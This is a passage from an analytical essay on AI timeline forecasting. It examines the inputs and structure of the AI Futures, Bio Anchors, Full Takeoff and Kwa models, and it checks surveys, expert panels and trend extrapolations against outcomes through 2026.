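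From then on, AI does all the research, and the pace of progress depends on whether each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last. Improving research taste shortens the doublings, while the growing difficulty of finding new ideas lengthens them. With Lifland's median inputs, and without extra chips or better coding, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. In 38% of his simulations, the doublings get shorter. The model projects this process up to superintelligence, defined as AI whose lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the typical professional at virtually all cognitive tasks.

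The group says that data support only some of the inputs. The table shows the main inputs, with values from the group's 2026 updates where the values changed.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current time horizon | About 12 hours at 50% in February 2026 | METR's tests | Measured, roughly |
| Current doubling time of the horizon | 4 months (Kokotajlo), 4.5 months (Lifland) | METR's trend and the forecasters' reading of it | Adjusted |
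| Future computing power and staff | Slower growth than in the past | Past growth and expected shortages | Adjusted |
| Speed at which research taste improves | Slope of 2.3 (Lifland), 3 (Kokotajlo) | How fast AI has passed through the human range on other measures | Adjusted |
| Change from one doubling of the horizon to the next | Each easier than the last | Arguments about very long tasks | Judged |
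| Horizon of an Automated Coder | 1 year at 80% (Kokotajlo) | Impressions of current AI | Judged |
| Value of a top researcher's experiments compared with a median researcher's | 4 times | Estimates, revised after an outside test | Judged |

New evidence can change parameters that forecasters set by judgment, such as the required horizon. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo lowered it from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With steady doublings every four months, that change alone brings the Automated Coder forward by about six months. Opus 4.6 was also one of the new data points that led Kokotajlo and Lifland to shorten the doubling time, which had been 5.5 months. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Opus 4.6 therefore affected Kokotajlo's forecast twice, through its measured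 performance and through his impression of it. That may be reasonable, but it makes the update look better supported by independent evidence than it was.

### Coding uplift in place of time horizons

By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues had largely lost confidence in the required horizon. They wrote that it was unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough for an Automated Coder, and that people still disagreed strongly about superexponential growth. They added two other ways to set the requirement, coding uplift and company revenue, and gave the most weight to uplift.

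Kokotajlo had wanted to extrapolate uplift in December but did not have the data. The advantage of using uplift is that the required level is less uncertain than the required time horizon, which he thought could be anywhere from one month to a hundred years, a range of more than ten doublings. He put the required uplift at 20x, while the full model gives 32x. Using 32x instead of 20x adds less than four months in the simple version of the calculation.

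The simple version is the one from the first section, which we can write as

months to wait = doubling time × log2((required uplift − 1) / (current uplift − 1))

With Kokotajlo's values this is 5 × log2(19 / 1), or 21 months, which gives May 2028. The table shows the results for other estimates of uplift in August 2026.

| Current uplift | Doublings needed | Date if each takes 5 months | Date if each takes 3.5 months |
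|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | 8.9 | April 2030 | March 2029 |
| 1.2x | 6.6 | May 2029 | July 2028 |
| 2x | 4.2 | May 2028 | November 2027 |
| 4x | 2.7 | September 2027 | May 2027 |

METR thinks its study's figures of 1.04x and 1.2x are too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part when they might have to work without it. The AI Futures Project thinks Anthropic's employees, whose survey answers gave the 4x figure, probably overestimate how much AI helps them. Kokotajlo also took into account a private estimate of 1.7x by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which covers all labour in AI research, not just coding.

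According to its report, OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If 60 people with agents are worth as much as 100 without them, agents make each person's work worth about 1.7 times as much. This figure is close to Greenblatt's estimate and also covers more than coding. The question resembles the definition of an Automated Coder, an AI that a company would give up all its human engineers to keep. But the answers are opinions about a hypothetical trade, and people who use a tool all day may find it hard to remember how fast they worked before.

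The evidence on the growth of uplift is weaker still. The doubling time of about two months comes from two surveys at Anthropic. In September 2025, the median answer among 30 heavy users of its coding tool was 1.25x. The 4x figure from seven months later is a different kind of average and concerns a much stronger AI system, Claude Mythos Preview. The AI Futures Project correctly argues that a constant bias among employees would not affect the growth rate very much, but these differences between the surveys mean that part of the increase may come from the method.

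Although METR can measure horizons consistently, nobody knows which horizon to extrapolate to. The required uplift is easier to estimate, but published figures for current uplift range from almost nothing to fourfold. In the table, that range moves the date by two and a half years when each doubling takes five months.

### Agreement between three methods

The revenue method relates the leading AI company's revenue to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure combining many tests. Revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the group estimates that the leading AI systems now gain about 15 points a year. The forecaster then guesses how much a company would earn once it had an Automated Coder. Because the score depends on effective compute, this method can account for a slowdown in building data centres, which a plain extrapolation of revenue over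 time cannot. It leaves out other causes of revenue growth, such as a company using more of its chips to serve customers.

With Kokotajlo's inputs, the time horizon, uplift and revenue methods all gave nearly the same date. He said he had guessed the inputs without working out what they implied, so the agreement made him slightly more confident. His overall median for the Automated Coder was November 2027. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, gave January 2029. Lifland gave January 2030, with a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

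The AI Futures Project admits that its forecasters may have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views" when they chose the inputs. They tried not to look at the results first, but Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his own uplift values.

Even without such a bias, the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. All three methods use the same projections of computing power and the same account of how AI speeds up research. Each also needs a judgement about what an Automated Coder would look like, and Kokotajlo makes all three judgements. If he thinks that an Automated Coder is close, he will tend to choose a modest horizon, uplift and revenue. The agreement is still some evidence, because the data for the three methods come from different places. It would be stronger evidence if different people had independently set the inputs for each method.

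### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026, METR published direct evidence about the feedback that these models try to forecast. After 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data, four METR researchers concluded that the company's AI was improving about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

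Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes the main evidence that METR could share. Anthropic had used one scale to score every AI system it had built, including three that were better than any it had released. From about October 2025, the line through those scores became roughly twice as steep. Zvi points out that with only the public systems, someone could still argue that there had been a single jump and no lasting change in pace.

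METR's best guess is that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind this judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Much of this evidence, METR adds, had several plausible interpretations. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

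The acceleration may have other explanations. METR ruled out extra computing power as the cause and thought hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not have sustained it for a year. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose work Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. METR saw far more of Anthropic's data than they did, which is a good reason to give its view more weight. But outsiders can't properly compare the two analyses while the most important evidence is secret.

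The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts sharply towards 2027 after the report. The direction of that change seems reasonable, but METR's result does not measure the coding uplift that the uplift model takes as input. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one, so AI multiplied it by about 1.7. Coding is only one part of research, and faster coding does not provide more computing power for experiments, so the uplift in coding alone was probably higher. If it was 2x in October, the simple model with five-month doublings puts the Automated Coder in the summer of 2028. If it was 4x, the date is late 2027. Choosing between them requires knowing how much a shortage of computing power slows research, which Whitfill and Wu's data could not settle.

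## What happens when the inputs or the structure are changed

Forecasters can test how much a forecast depends on uncertain choices, such as the estimate of current coding uplift, by running the same model with someone else's inputs, replacing old guesses with later data, or building a different model for the same question. They have tried all three, but they usually changed several things at once.

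### Bio Anchors with other people's inputs

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests, and 89 experts on catastrophic risks. Three of the questions were close to inputs in Bio Anchors: the price of computation, the cost of the largest AI experiment, and how much less computation it would take to match AlexNet's results on images.

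In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar put the superforecasters' median answers into Cotra's model. Only 31 or 32 superforecasters had answered each question.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10^18 in 2025 (her 2022 revision) | 7 × 10^17 in 2024 |
| Time for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
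| Time for that cost to double | 2.5 years on average | 8.4 years |
| Time for the required computation to halve | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

The participants were not asked about the distribution for the computation required in 2020, which stayed as Cotra had set it, including the effective horizon lengths and the weights of the anchors.

Participants had also given ranges for their answers, so Hadshar reran the model twice, once with the ends of the ranges that make transformative AI arrive earliest and once with the ends that make it arrive latest.

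| Inputs | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 8% | 46% | 78% | about 2050 |
| Superforecasters' medians | 3% | 20% | 60% | about 2090 |
| Superforecasters' early ends | 6% | 32% | 71% | about 2065 |
| Superforecasters' late ends | 1% | 7% | 31% | after 2100 |

Spending accounts for more of the 40-year shift than any other input. Cotra expected the cost of the largest run to double every two years between 2025 and 2040, from $1 billion to about $180 billion. The superforecasters' figures give about $130 million in 2040, less than a thousandth of hers. They also expected the price of computation to fall more slowly, mainly because they put less weight on new technologies such as optical computing. They expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, but this offset only part of the difference in spending and computation prices.

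The two sets of inputs cover slightly different things. Participants forecast the retail price of a chip, whereas Cotra allowed for discounts that can cut the price for big companies by a factor of two or three. Participants also forecast the rate of progress on classifying images, which Cotra had lowered before applying it to transformative AI. Hadshar applied a similar reduction to the superforecasters' figure, and the results hardly changed.

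There is also little reason to think that the superforecasters' inputs were better than Cotra's. Many of them estimated current spending and multiplied it by a modest factor. Epoch AI estimates that by 2023 a training run had already cost more than the $35 million they expected for the end of 2024. The comparison replaces one set of judgements with another, so it shows a lot about how sensitive Bio Anchors is to its inputs but little about when transformative AI will arrive.

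In the discussion of a follow-up post, Kokotajlo objected that the exercise left out the required computation, which he considers by far the most important input. One reply was that the superforecasters would probably have forecast higher spending if they had shared his low estimate of the required computation. That seems right, since companies spend more on AI when they expect more from it. Combining one group's spending forecast with another person's estimate of the required computation can therefore produce a set of inputs that nobody believes.

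At the end of the tournament, the institute asked participants directly for the chance of transformative AI by 2070. It defined transformative AI as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%. The median superforecaster said 3.75%. With the superforecasters' inputs, Bio Anchors gives about 35% by 2070. Epoch AI's Direct Approach estimates the required computation from how AI performance improves with scale, instead of from biology. With forecasts from the same tournament, it gives 53%.

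Part of the gap between 3.75% and 35% comes from the definition, because a company could afford the training run without the world economy growing by 15%. But the superforecasters also gave only a 13% chance to artificial general intelligence by 2070, even though they could count it as achieved if cheap AI became a full substitute for human labour. Hadshar thinks they would be unlikely to accept the assumptions of Cotra's model, especially its distribution for the required computation. They may have had good reasons that the model leaves out. But their direct answers were not very consistent. In the same survey they gave 15% growth only a 3% chance by 2100, which is lower than their 3.75% for 2070, although the chance cannot fall with a later deadline.

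### Bio Anchors with measured growth

In 2025, John Crox compared the growth in effective compute that Cotra and Davidson had assumed with Epoch AI's estimates of actual growth. Alexander, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, puts the assumed growth at 3.6x a year and the measured growth at 10.7x. He describes the distance that AI had to cover as about twelve orders of magnitude, which would take it from the 10^23 FLOP used to train GPT-3 to 10^35. The time this takes is

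12 / log10(3.6) = 21.6 years

12 / log10(10.7) = 11.7 years

Counting from 2020, the dates are about 2042 and 2032. If anything, this comparison understates the error, because Cotra's median was about 2050, so she can't have assumed growth of 3.6x a year throughout. The 3.6x rate presumably describes the years before 2025, when she expected spending to rise fastest. The trends she assumed after 2025 multiply to only about 2.6x a year, and at that rate twelve orders of magnitude take more than 28 years.

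We can also work out which input did the damage. Cotra assumed that algorithms would improve by about 1.3x a year, so the rest of the 3.6x, about 2.8x, was growth in computation. The measured 10.7x consists of 3.6x from computation and 3.0x from algorithms. (It is a coincidence that 3.6x appears twice.)

| Growth in computation | Algorithmic progress | Years for twelve orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
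| 2.8x (assumed) | 1.3x (assumed) | 21.6 |
| 3.6x (measured) | 1.3x (assumed) | 18.0 |
| 2.8x (assumed) | 1.7x (Hernandez and Brown's rate) | 18.0 |
| 2.8x (assumed) | 3.0x (measured) | 13.1 |
| 3.6x (measured) | 3.0x (measured) | 11.7 |

Correcting algorithmic progress alone removes 8.5 of the 9.9 years, which supports Alexander's claim that one better input would have brought Cotra close to the forecasts of early 2026. He also argued, in a discussion on Astral Codex Ten, that her date would have been far too late even if she had rounded Hernandez and Brown's figure up instead of down. The table largely supports this, since using Hernandez and Brown's rate without Cotra's slowdown saves less than four years, and the other five came from their study itself.

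Epoch AI estimated the 3.0x figure from a limited number of AI models and could not fully separate better algorithms from better training data, so "measured" is slightly too strong a word for it. The estimate is still a much better guide to progress at the frontier than a study of image classifiers.

Crox then re-ran Davidson's Full Takeoff Model. Alexander reports that it gives a date of 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers, but Epoch AI had measured only one of the two inputs Crox changed. The other was the share of AI research that existing systems could do. Crox put it at 2.5% for the systems of late 2024, thought anything from 1% to 10% was reasonable, and admitted it was hard to base the figure on data.

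This guess changes the estimate of how much computation full automation needs. In Davidson's model, AI that can do all tasks needs six orders of magnitude more effective compute than AI that can do 1% of them. Crox estimated that the best systems of 2024 had about 10^27 FLOP of effective compute. If they could already do 2.5% of the tasks, full automation needs about 2 × 10^32 FLOP, which is 5,000 times less than Davidson's central guess of 10^36.

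| Inputs changed in the Full Takeoff Model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None (online version) | about 2040 |
| Growth in effective compute | late 2034 |
| Share of AI research that AI can already do | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

Using the measured growth rate alone brings the date forward by more than five years, and using the guess about automation alone brings it forward by eight. Using both brings it forward by less than the sum of the two, because faster growth saves less time when less progress is needed. Crox's date of 2030 is an average that also allows for slower growth in computing power. In his three scenarios, full automation arrives in 2026, in 2027 or 2028, and in 2035. For the 2035 scenario, he assumed that AI could do only 1% of AI research and that the remaining tasks were harder to automate.

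So the new data alone support a date in the mid-2030s, and moving it to 2030 requires a judgement about what AI could already do. That judgement at least concerned existing systems that researchers could observe, whereas Cotra had to guess the horizon length of a system nobody had built.

Epoch AI's GATE has a different structure but also takes its requirement from Bio Anchors. With its median inputs, it predicts artificial general intelligence in 2034, according to the AI Futures Project. Davidson's model gives a similar date when only the growth rate is updated. The agreement may be partly coincidence, because the planner in GATE invests far more than real companies do.

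### Two models by the same forecasters

The AI Futures Project changed both the inputs and the structure when it replaced the AI 2027 model in December 2025. With Lifland's median inputs, the old model's time-horizon method predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new model predicted one in December 2031. The project broke down this difference of about five years.

| Change | Delay | Kind of change |
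|---|---|---|
| New estimates of inputs, mostly for the growth of time horizons | 1 year | Data and judgement |
| Less help from AI with research before the superhuman coder | 2 years | Structure |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year | Adjusted inputs |
| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | 1 year | Structure |

New measurements, which showed the 80% time horizon growing more slowly than Lifland's earlier inputs implied, account for about 0.6 of the five years. This result depends on the choice of measure, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had done well on the 50% horizon, which the comparison does not use.

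One of the two causes of the two-year delay is that the old model left out diminishing returns to software research. If AI doubled the speed of research and kept it there, software in the model would improve twice as fast forever. In reality, each further improvement takes more work, so the benefit fades. The forecasters had not realised they were assuming the benefit would last.

The other cause is how the old model estimated AI's effect on research speed between now and the arrival of the superhuman coder. It assumed that AI halfway there, in orders of magnitude of effective compute, would provide half of the eventual speed-up on a logarithmic scale. In a hypothetical case where AI speeds up research 1.1x today and a superhuman coder would speed it up 10x, AI at the halfway point would speed it up 3.3x. Those large early gains moved the superhuman coder's forecast arrival earlier. The new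 model gives much smaller speed-ups for the intermediate period. A bug in the old code accounts for half of this difference, and the forecasters' choice of an optimistic method accounts for the rest.

About three years of the five-year shift therefore came from structure, including a plain mistake, and most of the rest came from judgement. The shift also depends on which version of the old model we compare. The version in which time horizons double at a steady rate gave September 2028, which reduces the shift to three and a quarter years.

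A Monte Carlo simulation of the old model could not have revealed these problems, because every run had the same bug and omitted the same diminishing returns. In the new model, the superhuman coder has only a 9% chance of arriving before the old model's median date. The spread of either model's results therefore greatly understates the full uncertainty.

In the old model's takeoff forecast, once AI did all the research, each doubling of its effect on research speed took about 70% as long as the one before. In the new model, with Lifland's median inputs, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last if only research taste improves. If the first doubling takes six months, infinitely many doublings fit into 20 months under the old forecast, while the tenth doubling alone takes 31 months under the new one. The group attributes most of this change to a lower estimate of one adjusted parameter,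 the rate at which AI's research taste improves.

### A model with eight inputs

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher who summarized the model, was particularly worried about the parameter that determines how much easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. Changing it alone can move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa suspects that time horizons are too poorly defined for anyone to determine its value.

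He spent about 15 hours on an alternative with eight parameters and no time horizons, which he describes in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026). It has two equations, which we can write as

growth rate of S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ / S^β

f = 1 / (1 + (E / (C × S))^v)

S is the efficiency of AI software, L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so each of those tasks gets 1/(1 − f) times as much human labour. The exponents α and ζ determine how much it helps to add labour and computing power, and β determines how quickly ideas get harder to find.

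The second equation converts effective compute, C × S, into the share of tasks that AI can do. E is the level of effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and v determines how fast the share rises as AI improves. The share approaches 100% but never reaches it.

| Input | Kwa's value or range |
|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | 5x a year |
| Share of tasks automated in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
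| Slowness of automation, 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Difficulty of finding ideas, β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Combined returns to labour and computing power, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| Labour's part of those returns, α / (α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Human researchers | Doubling every year until 2029, then growing 10% a year |
| Computing power | 2.6x a year until 2029, then slowing gradually |

Kwa repeatedly sampled the uncertain inputs from these ranges. The median date at which AI can do 99% of AI research is in 2032, though his note gives both the middle and the end of that year. In most runs, research output by 2035 is 300 to 3,000 times its starting level.

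The second equation gives a quick way to estimate the date, because it implies that the odds of automation, f / (1 − f), rise in proportion to (C × S)^v. If AI can do a third of the tasks now, the odds are 0.5. Reaching 99% automation means raising the odds to 99, a 198-fold increase, so effective compute, C × S, has to grow by a factor of 198^(1/v). At Kwa's starting rates, it grows by a factor of 5 × 2.6 = 13 a year.

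| 1/v | Growth needed in effective compute | Years at 13x a year | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2,800x | 3.1 | Early 2029 |
| 3 | 7.8 million x | 6.2 | Early 2032 |
| 4.2 | 4.4 billion x | 8.7 | Late 2034 |

The middle row comes within a year of Kwa's median even though the shortcut ignores the feedback from automation to research, which is weak in his model. With α at about 0.21, the middle of its range, automating 99% of the tasks multiplies research output by only 100^0.21, or about 2.6. The date depends mainly on how fast effective compute is already growing and how much effective compute AI needs to take over the remaining tasks. Forecasters can estimate the growth at least roughly from data, but they have to rely on judgment to estimate how much AI needs.

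Kwa's own sensitivity analysis produces a similar result. The inputs 1/v and β have the largest effects, and the others matter little. With β at 0.9, the median date is still 2034. With 1/v at 3.6, it is about 2036, later than the shortcut suggests, because by then computing power is growing more slowly and ideas are harder to find.

Kwa concludes from this and other variations that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress hits a wall or somebody deliberately slows it. This conclusion is too strong, because his own range for 1/v goes up to 4.2 and his colleague David Rein prefers a range of 2.1 to 4.2, so values above 3.6 can hardly be unreasonable.

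Kwa's model is better evidence for a weaker claim, that finding certain features of the AI Futures Model far-fetched is not enough by itself to reject its dates. Kwa deliberately left out several features that make the larger model fast, such as time horizons that grow superexponentially, AI that can do all of the coding, and superhuman research taste. One of his other choices speeds his model up, because it lets computing power make up for a shortage of labour more easily than the larger model does. In most runs, AI still does nearly all AI research by the early 2030s.

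Kwa's result does not confirm the AI Futures Model's inputs, because he borrowed some of them. His projection of computing power after 2030 approximates that model's, and he calls his parameter values "basically educated guesses from other AI timelines models and asking around." If the shared projection is too high, both models will give dates that are too early.

Leaving out time horizons also removes less uncertainty than it seems to. In the larger model, forecasters have to judge how long a task AI must manage before it can replace programmers, and how quickly it will get there. In the smaller one, they have to judge how much better AI must become before it can do the last tasks, which is largely the same uncertainty in different units. Kwa's range for 1/v moves the date by several years instead of two decades, but he has no data to justify the narrower range.

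He also could not test the model on the past, because there was almost no automation of AI research to predict before 2025. He suggests estimating v by repeating uplift studies over several years, or by giving older AI systems the work that people now give to newer ones. The second method would not require waiting for new models, and it would provide some evidence about v, the input that affects the date most.

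## How surveys, panels and models have compared with events

Nobody can score a forecast of transformative AI until its date has passed. But forecasters have also predicted test scores, company revenue and the solution of famous mathematical problems, and by late 2026 many of those results are known. Some of the predictions came from models, and others from people who simply stated what they expected in occasional surveys, on panels that answer new questions every month, or on websites where anyone can enter and revise a forecast.

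### Asking researchers for a date

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers that 2,778 of them gave in autumn 2023. All had recently published at one of six leading conferences and journals. Some estimated when machines, without help, would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, while others estimated this for every occupation. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

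These dates should be close together. If anything, the one for occupations should be earlier, because machines that are better at every task are also better at every job. The 2016 and 2022 surveys found a similar gap, and Grace and colleagues do not know why. Before answering the question about occupations, respondents had to consider particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and name one that machines would take over late. That may have made full automation seem more distant. Some respondents may also have estimated when companies would replace their staff, although they were instructed to consider only what was feasible.

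A second difference in wording also had a large effect. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The others gave the chance within three fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years. For tasks, the combined forecast reached 50% after 17 years among people who gave years and after 34 among those who gave probabilities. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the median answer to each version.

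| Machines are better at | People who gave years | People who gave probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 |
| Every occupation | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70, 90% in 100 | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 |

The typical researcher gave full automation within 20 years a 50%, 30% or 2% chance, depending on the wording of the question. AI Impacts randomly assigned each person one version of the questions about dates, so the groups should have held much the same views. Many respondents probably had no settled date in mind and worked one out on the spot, starting from whatever the question mentioned.

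A model avoids this fault because it produces a single distribution, so the year it gives for a probability always agrees with the probability it gives for that year. The distribution may still be wrong, but a forecaster who uses it can't hold two dates decades apart without noticing.

The researchers' forecasts for AI in general also shifted much more than their forecasts for particular tasks. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, their date for machines outdoing people at everything moved 13 years earlier, while their dates for 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys moved earlier by an average of one year.

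### How a survey produces a median

Grace and colleagues arrived at the year 2047 by fitting a smooth curve to each person's three estimates and then averaging the curves year by year. Adamczewski tried other ways of fitting and averaging the curves. The type of curve Grace and colleagues chose often can't pass through all three estimates, and in one case it turned a respondent's 90% chance within 150 years into 99.98%. But a more flexible curve hardly changes the combined forecast.

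The method of averaging matters much more. When Adamczewski took the median of the curves instead of the mean and combined the questions about tasks and occupations, the 50% date moved to 2073. He thinks there is a reasonable case for combining the questions, but has very little confidence that the median is better than the mean. His analysis also shows that the researchers disagreed widely, with the middle half giving full automation by 2048 anywhere from a 1% to a 60% chance.

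So a survey median also depends on structural assumptions, even though the respondents did not use a model. News reports have usually given the date for tasks and left out the later date for occupations, which makes researchers seem to expect human-level AI sooner.

*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the next survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the 50% dates were 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations. The date for tasks was 18 years away, down from 45 years in 2016. Only about 10% of invited researchers replied, and the sample probably included too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less of their research. The forecasts were also 21 months old when they came out, and AI had changed a great deal by then.

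### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports results from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which the institute surveys monthly. The panel includes computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from the AI industry, as well as superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains that the institute set up the panel because little work had systematically recorded the full range of opinion about AI. Repeating questions shows how each person's views change. Many of the questions concern events only months away, so the answers can be scored.

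In April and May 2026, the panel forecast when artificial general intelligence would arrive. The institute defined this as a commercially available AI that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all the non-physical tasks in their jobs, for at most five times the cost of a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this would happen, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

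The median answer of 2050 leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. Someone who gave both median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 50% = 40%, and would not reach even odds until sometime between 2050 and 2065.

Asking what the panel will agree on lets the institute settle the question later, but it also means that people are forecasting one another's opinions. This caused confusion over an earlier question about a scenario of rapid progress by 2030. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), in a blog post, reports the average expert's answer, 23%, as the chance that the scenario happens. The institute first described it the same way, then corrected its description. The experts had actually been asked to forecast what share of the panel would choose that scenario as the closest match to reality. Someone who was sure that AI would progress at a middling pace, and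 that a quarter of the panel would call it rapid, should have answered 25%.

The panel also rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. On average, experts gave a 24% chance of an impact comparable with that of agriculture and an 11% chance of a larger one, comparable with the rise of humans. Together, these outcomes are roughly what people mean by transformative AI. The superforecasters' total was slightly lower, at about 32%. The median answers on AGI imply only about a 20% chance by 2039, so the panel seems to think that AI could transform the world without matching professionals in every desk job. Or perhaps panelists, like respondents in the surveys of researchers, gave little thought to how the two questions relate.

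Forecasting platforms tend to give earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues report that in early 2026 the central estimates on prediction markets were in the 2030s. On platform questions about AGI, the expected wait had shrunk from about 50 years to about five, counted from 2025.

### Forecasts for 2026 and what happened

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared a range of forecasts with 18 months of results. Todd writes about AI and has been a member of LEAP since August 2025, so he was also scoring his own forecasts. The table combines his figures with the institute's. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a test of competitive programming. The revenue figures are annualised, showing what a company would earn in a year at its current rate.

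| Quantity | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% at the end of 2026 (Todd; most of the panel expected less) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | 23% at the end of 2026 (Todd; the panel's averages were well below this) | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 (superforecasters) and 3 (public) at the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
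| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion at the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% at the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Nearly all the forecasts in the table were too low. The exceptions are the experts' and superforecasters' figures for the time horizon, which AI had almost reached with more than seven months of the year left. Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, that experts did somewhat better, and that only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. He estimates that what they promised within six months took six to 18 months.

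His ranking does not hold for every question. On time horizons, the superforecasters' median for the end of 2026 was slightly higher than the experts'. The superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030 and the public by 2037. The horizon was growing fast in 2026, so the superforecasters will probably be closer on these questions. They know less about AI than the experts, which suggests that knowledge of the subject was not the main thing the panel lacked.

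Revenue is the only quantity Todd expects to have overestimated. His median forecast for the leading companies at the end of 2026 was $225 billion. In October that looked too high, though the likely figure was still within his range. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have a large effect on GDP or employment.

### Comparison with simple trend lines

The time-horizon question is a good test of whether people did better than a line on a graph, because the numbers needed to draw one were public. When the institute sent out its questions on 20 April 2026, the longest measured 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. A little over eight months remained in the year. We can extend that horizon at METR's original pace of one doubling every seven months, or at the pace between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, one doubling every 4.7 months:

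1.5 × 2^(8.4 / 7) = 3.4 hours

1.5 × 2^(8.4 / 4.7) = 5.2 hours

The experts' median exactly matched the older, slower trend. Less than three weeks later, METR reported that an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3.1 hours. Todd had predicted 6 hours for the end of the year, and in October that seemed about right.

Panel members' longer forecast is harder to explain. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 hours in 2030 would take about one and a quarter doublings, at more than two years each. The median expert therefore expected the trend to continue for eight months and then slow to less than a third of its old pace. Some may have had a reason, such as a coming shortage of chips. But they were answering separate questions, and it seems more likely that few of them checked one answer against the other, though a trend line would have made the conflict obvious.

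In a review from early 2026, Sarma and colleagues also projected that AI agents would complete week-long projects by the late 2020s if METR's long-run trend held. If the recent acceleration lasted, agents might do so in late 2026 or early 2027. GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon of about a working week in November 2026 fits the faster projection.

So extending the recent trend would have beaten most of the panel, but it was hard to know which trend to extend. Todd recalls that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or fade, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the two. That was sensible given the uncertainty, but he still underestimated progress. He also made a mistake that a calculation would have prevented. On a test where scores grow by a constant factor, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, but he had treated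 it as equivalent to going from 10% to 12%. He had corrected both problems by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

Trend lines can fail badly too, as the one for algorithmic progress in Bio Anchors did.

### Mathematics

The largest known forecasting error concerns mathematics. AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. In 2023, their combined forecast was 27 years, or about 2050. According to Todd, the median in December 2024 was about 2054.

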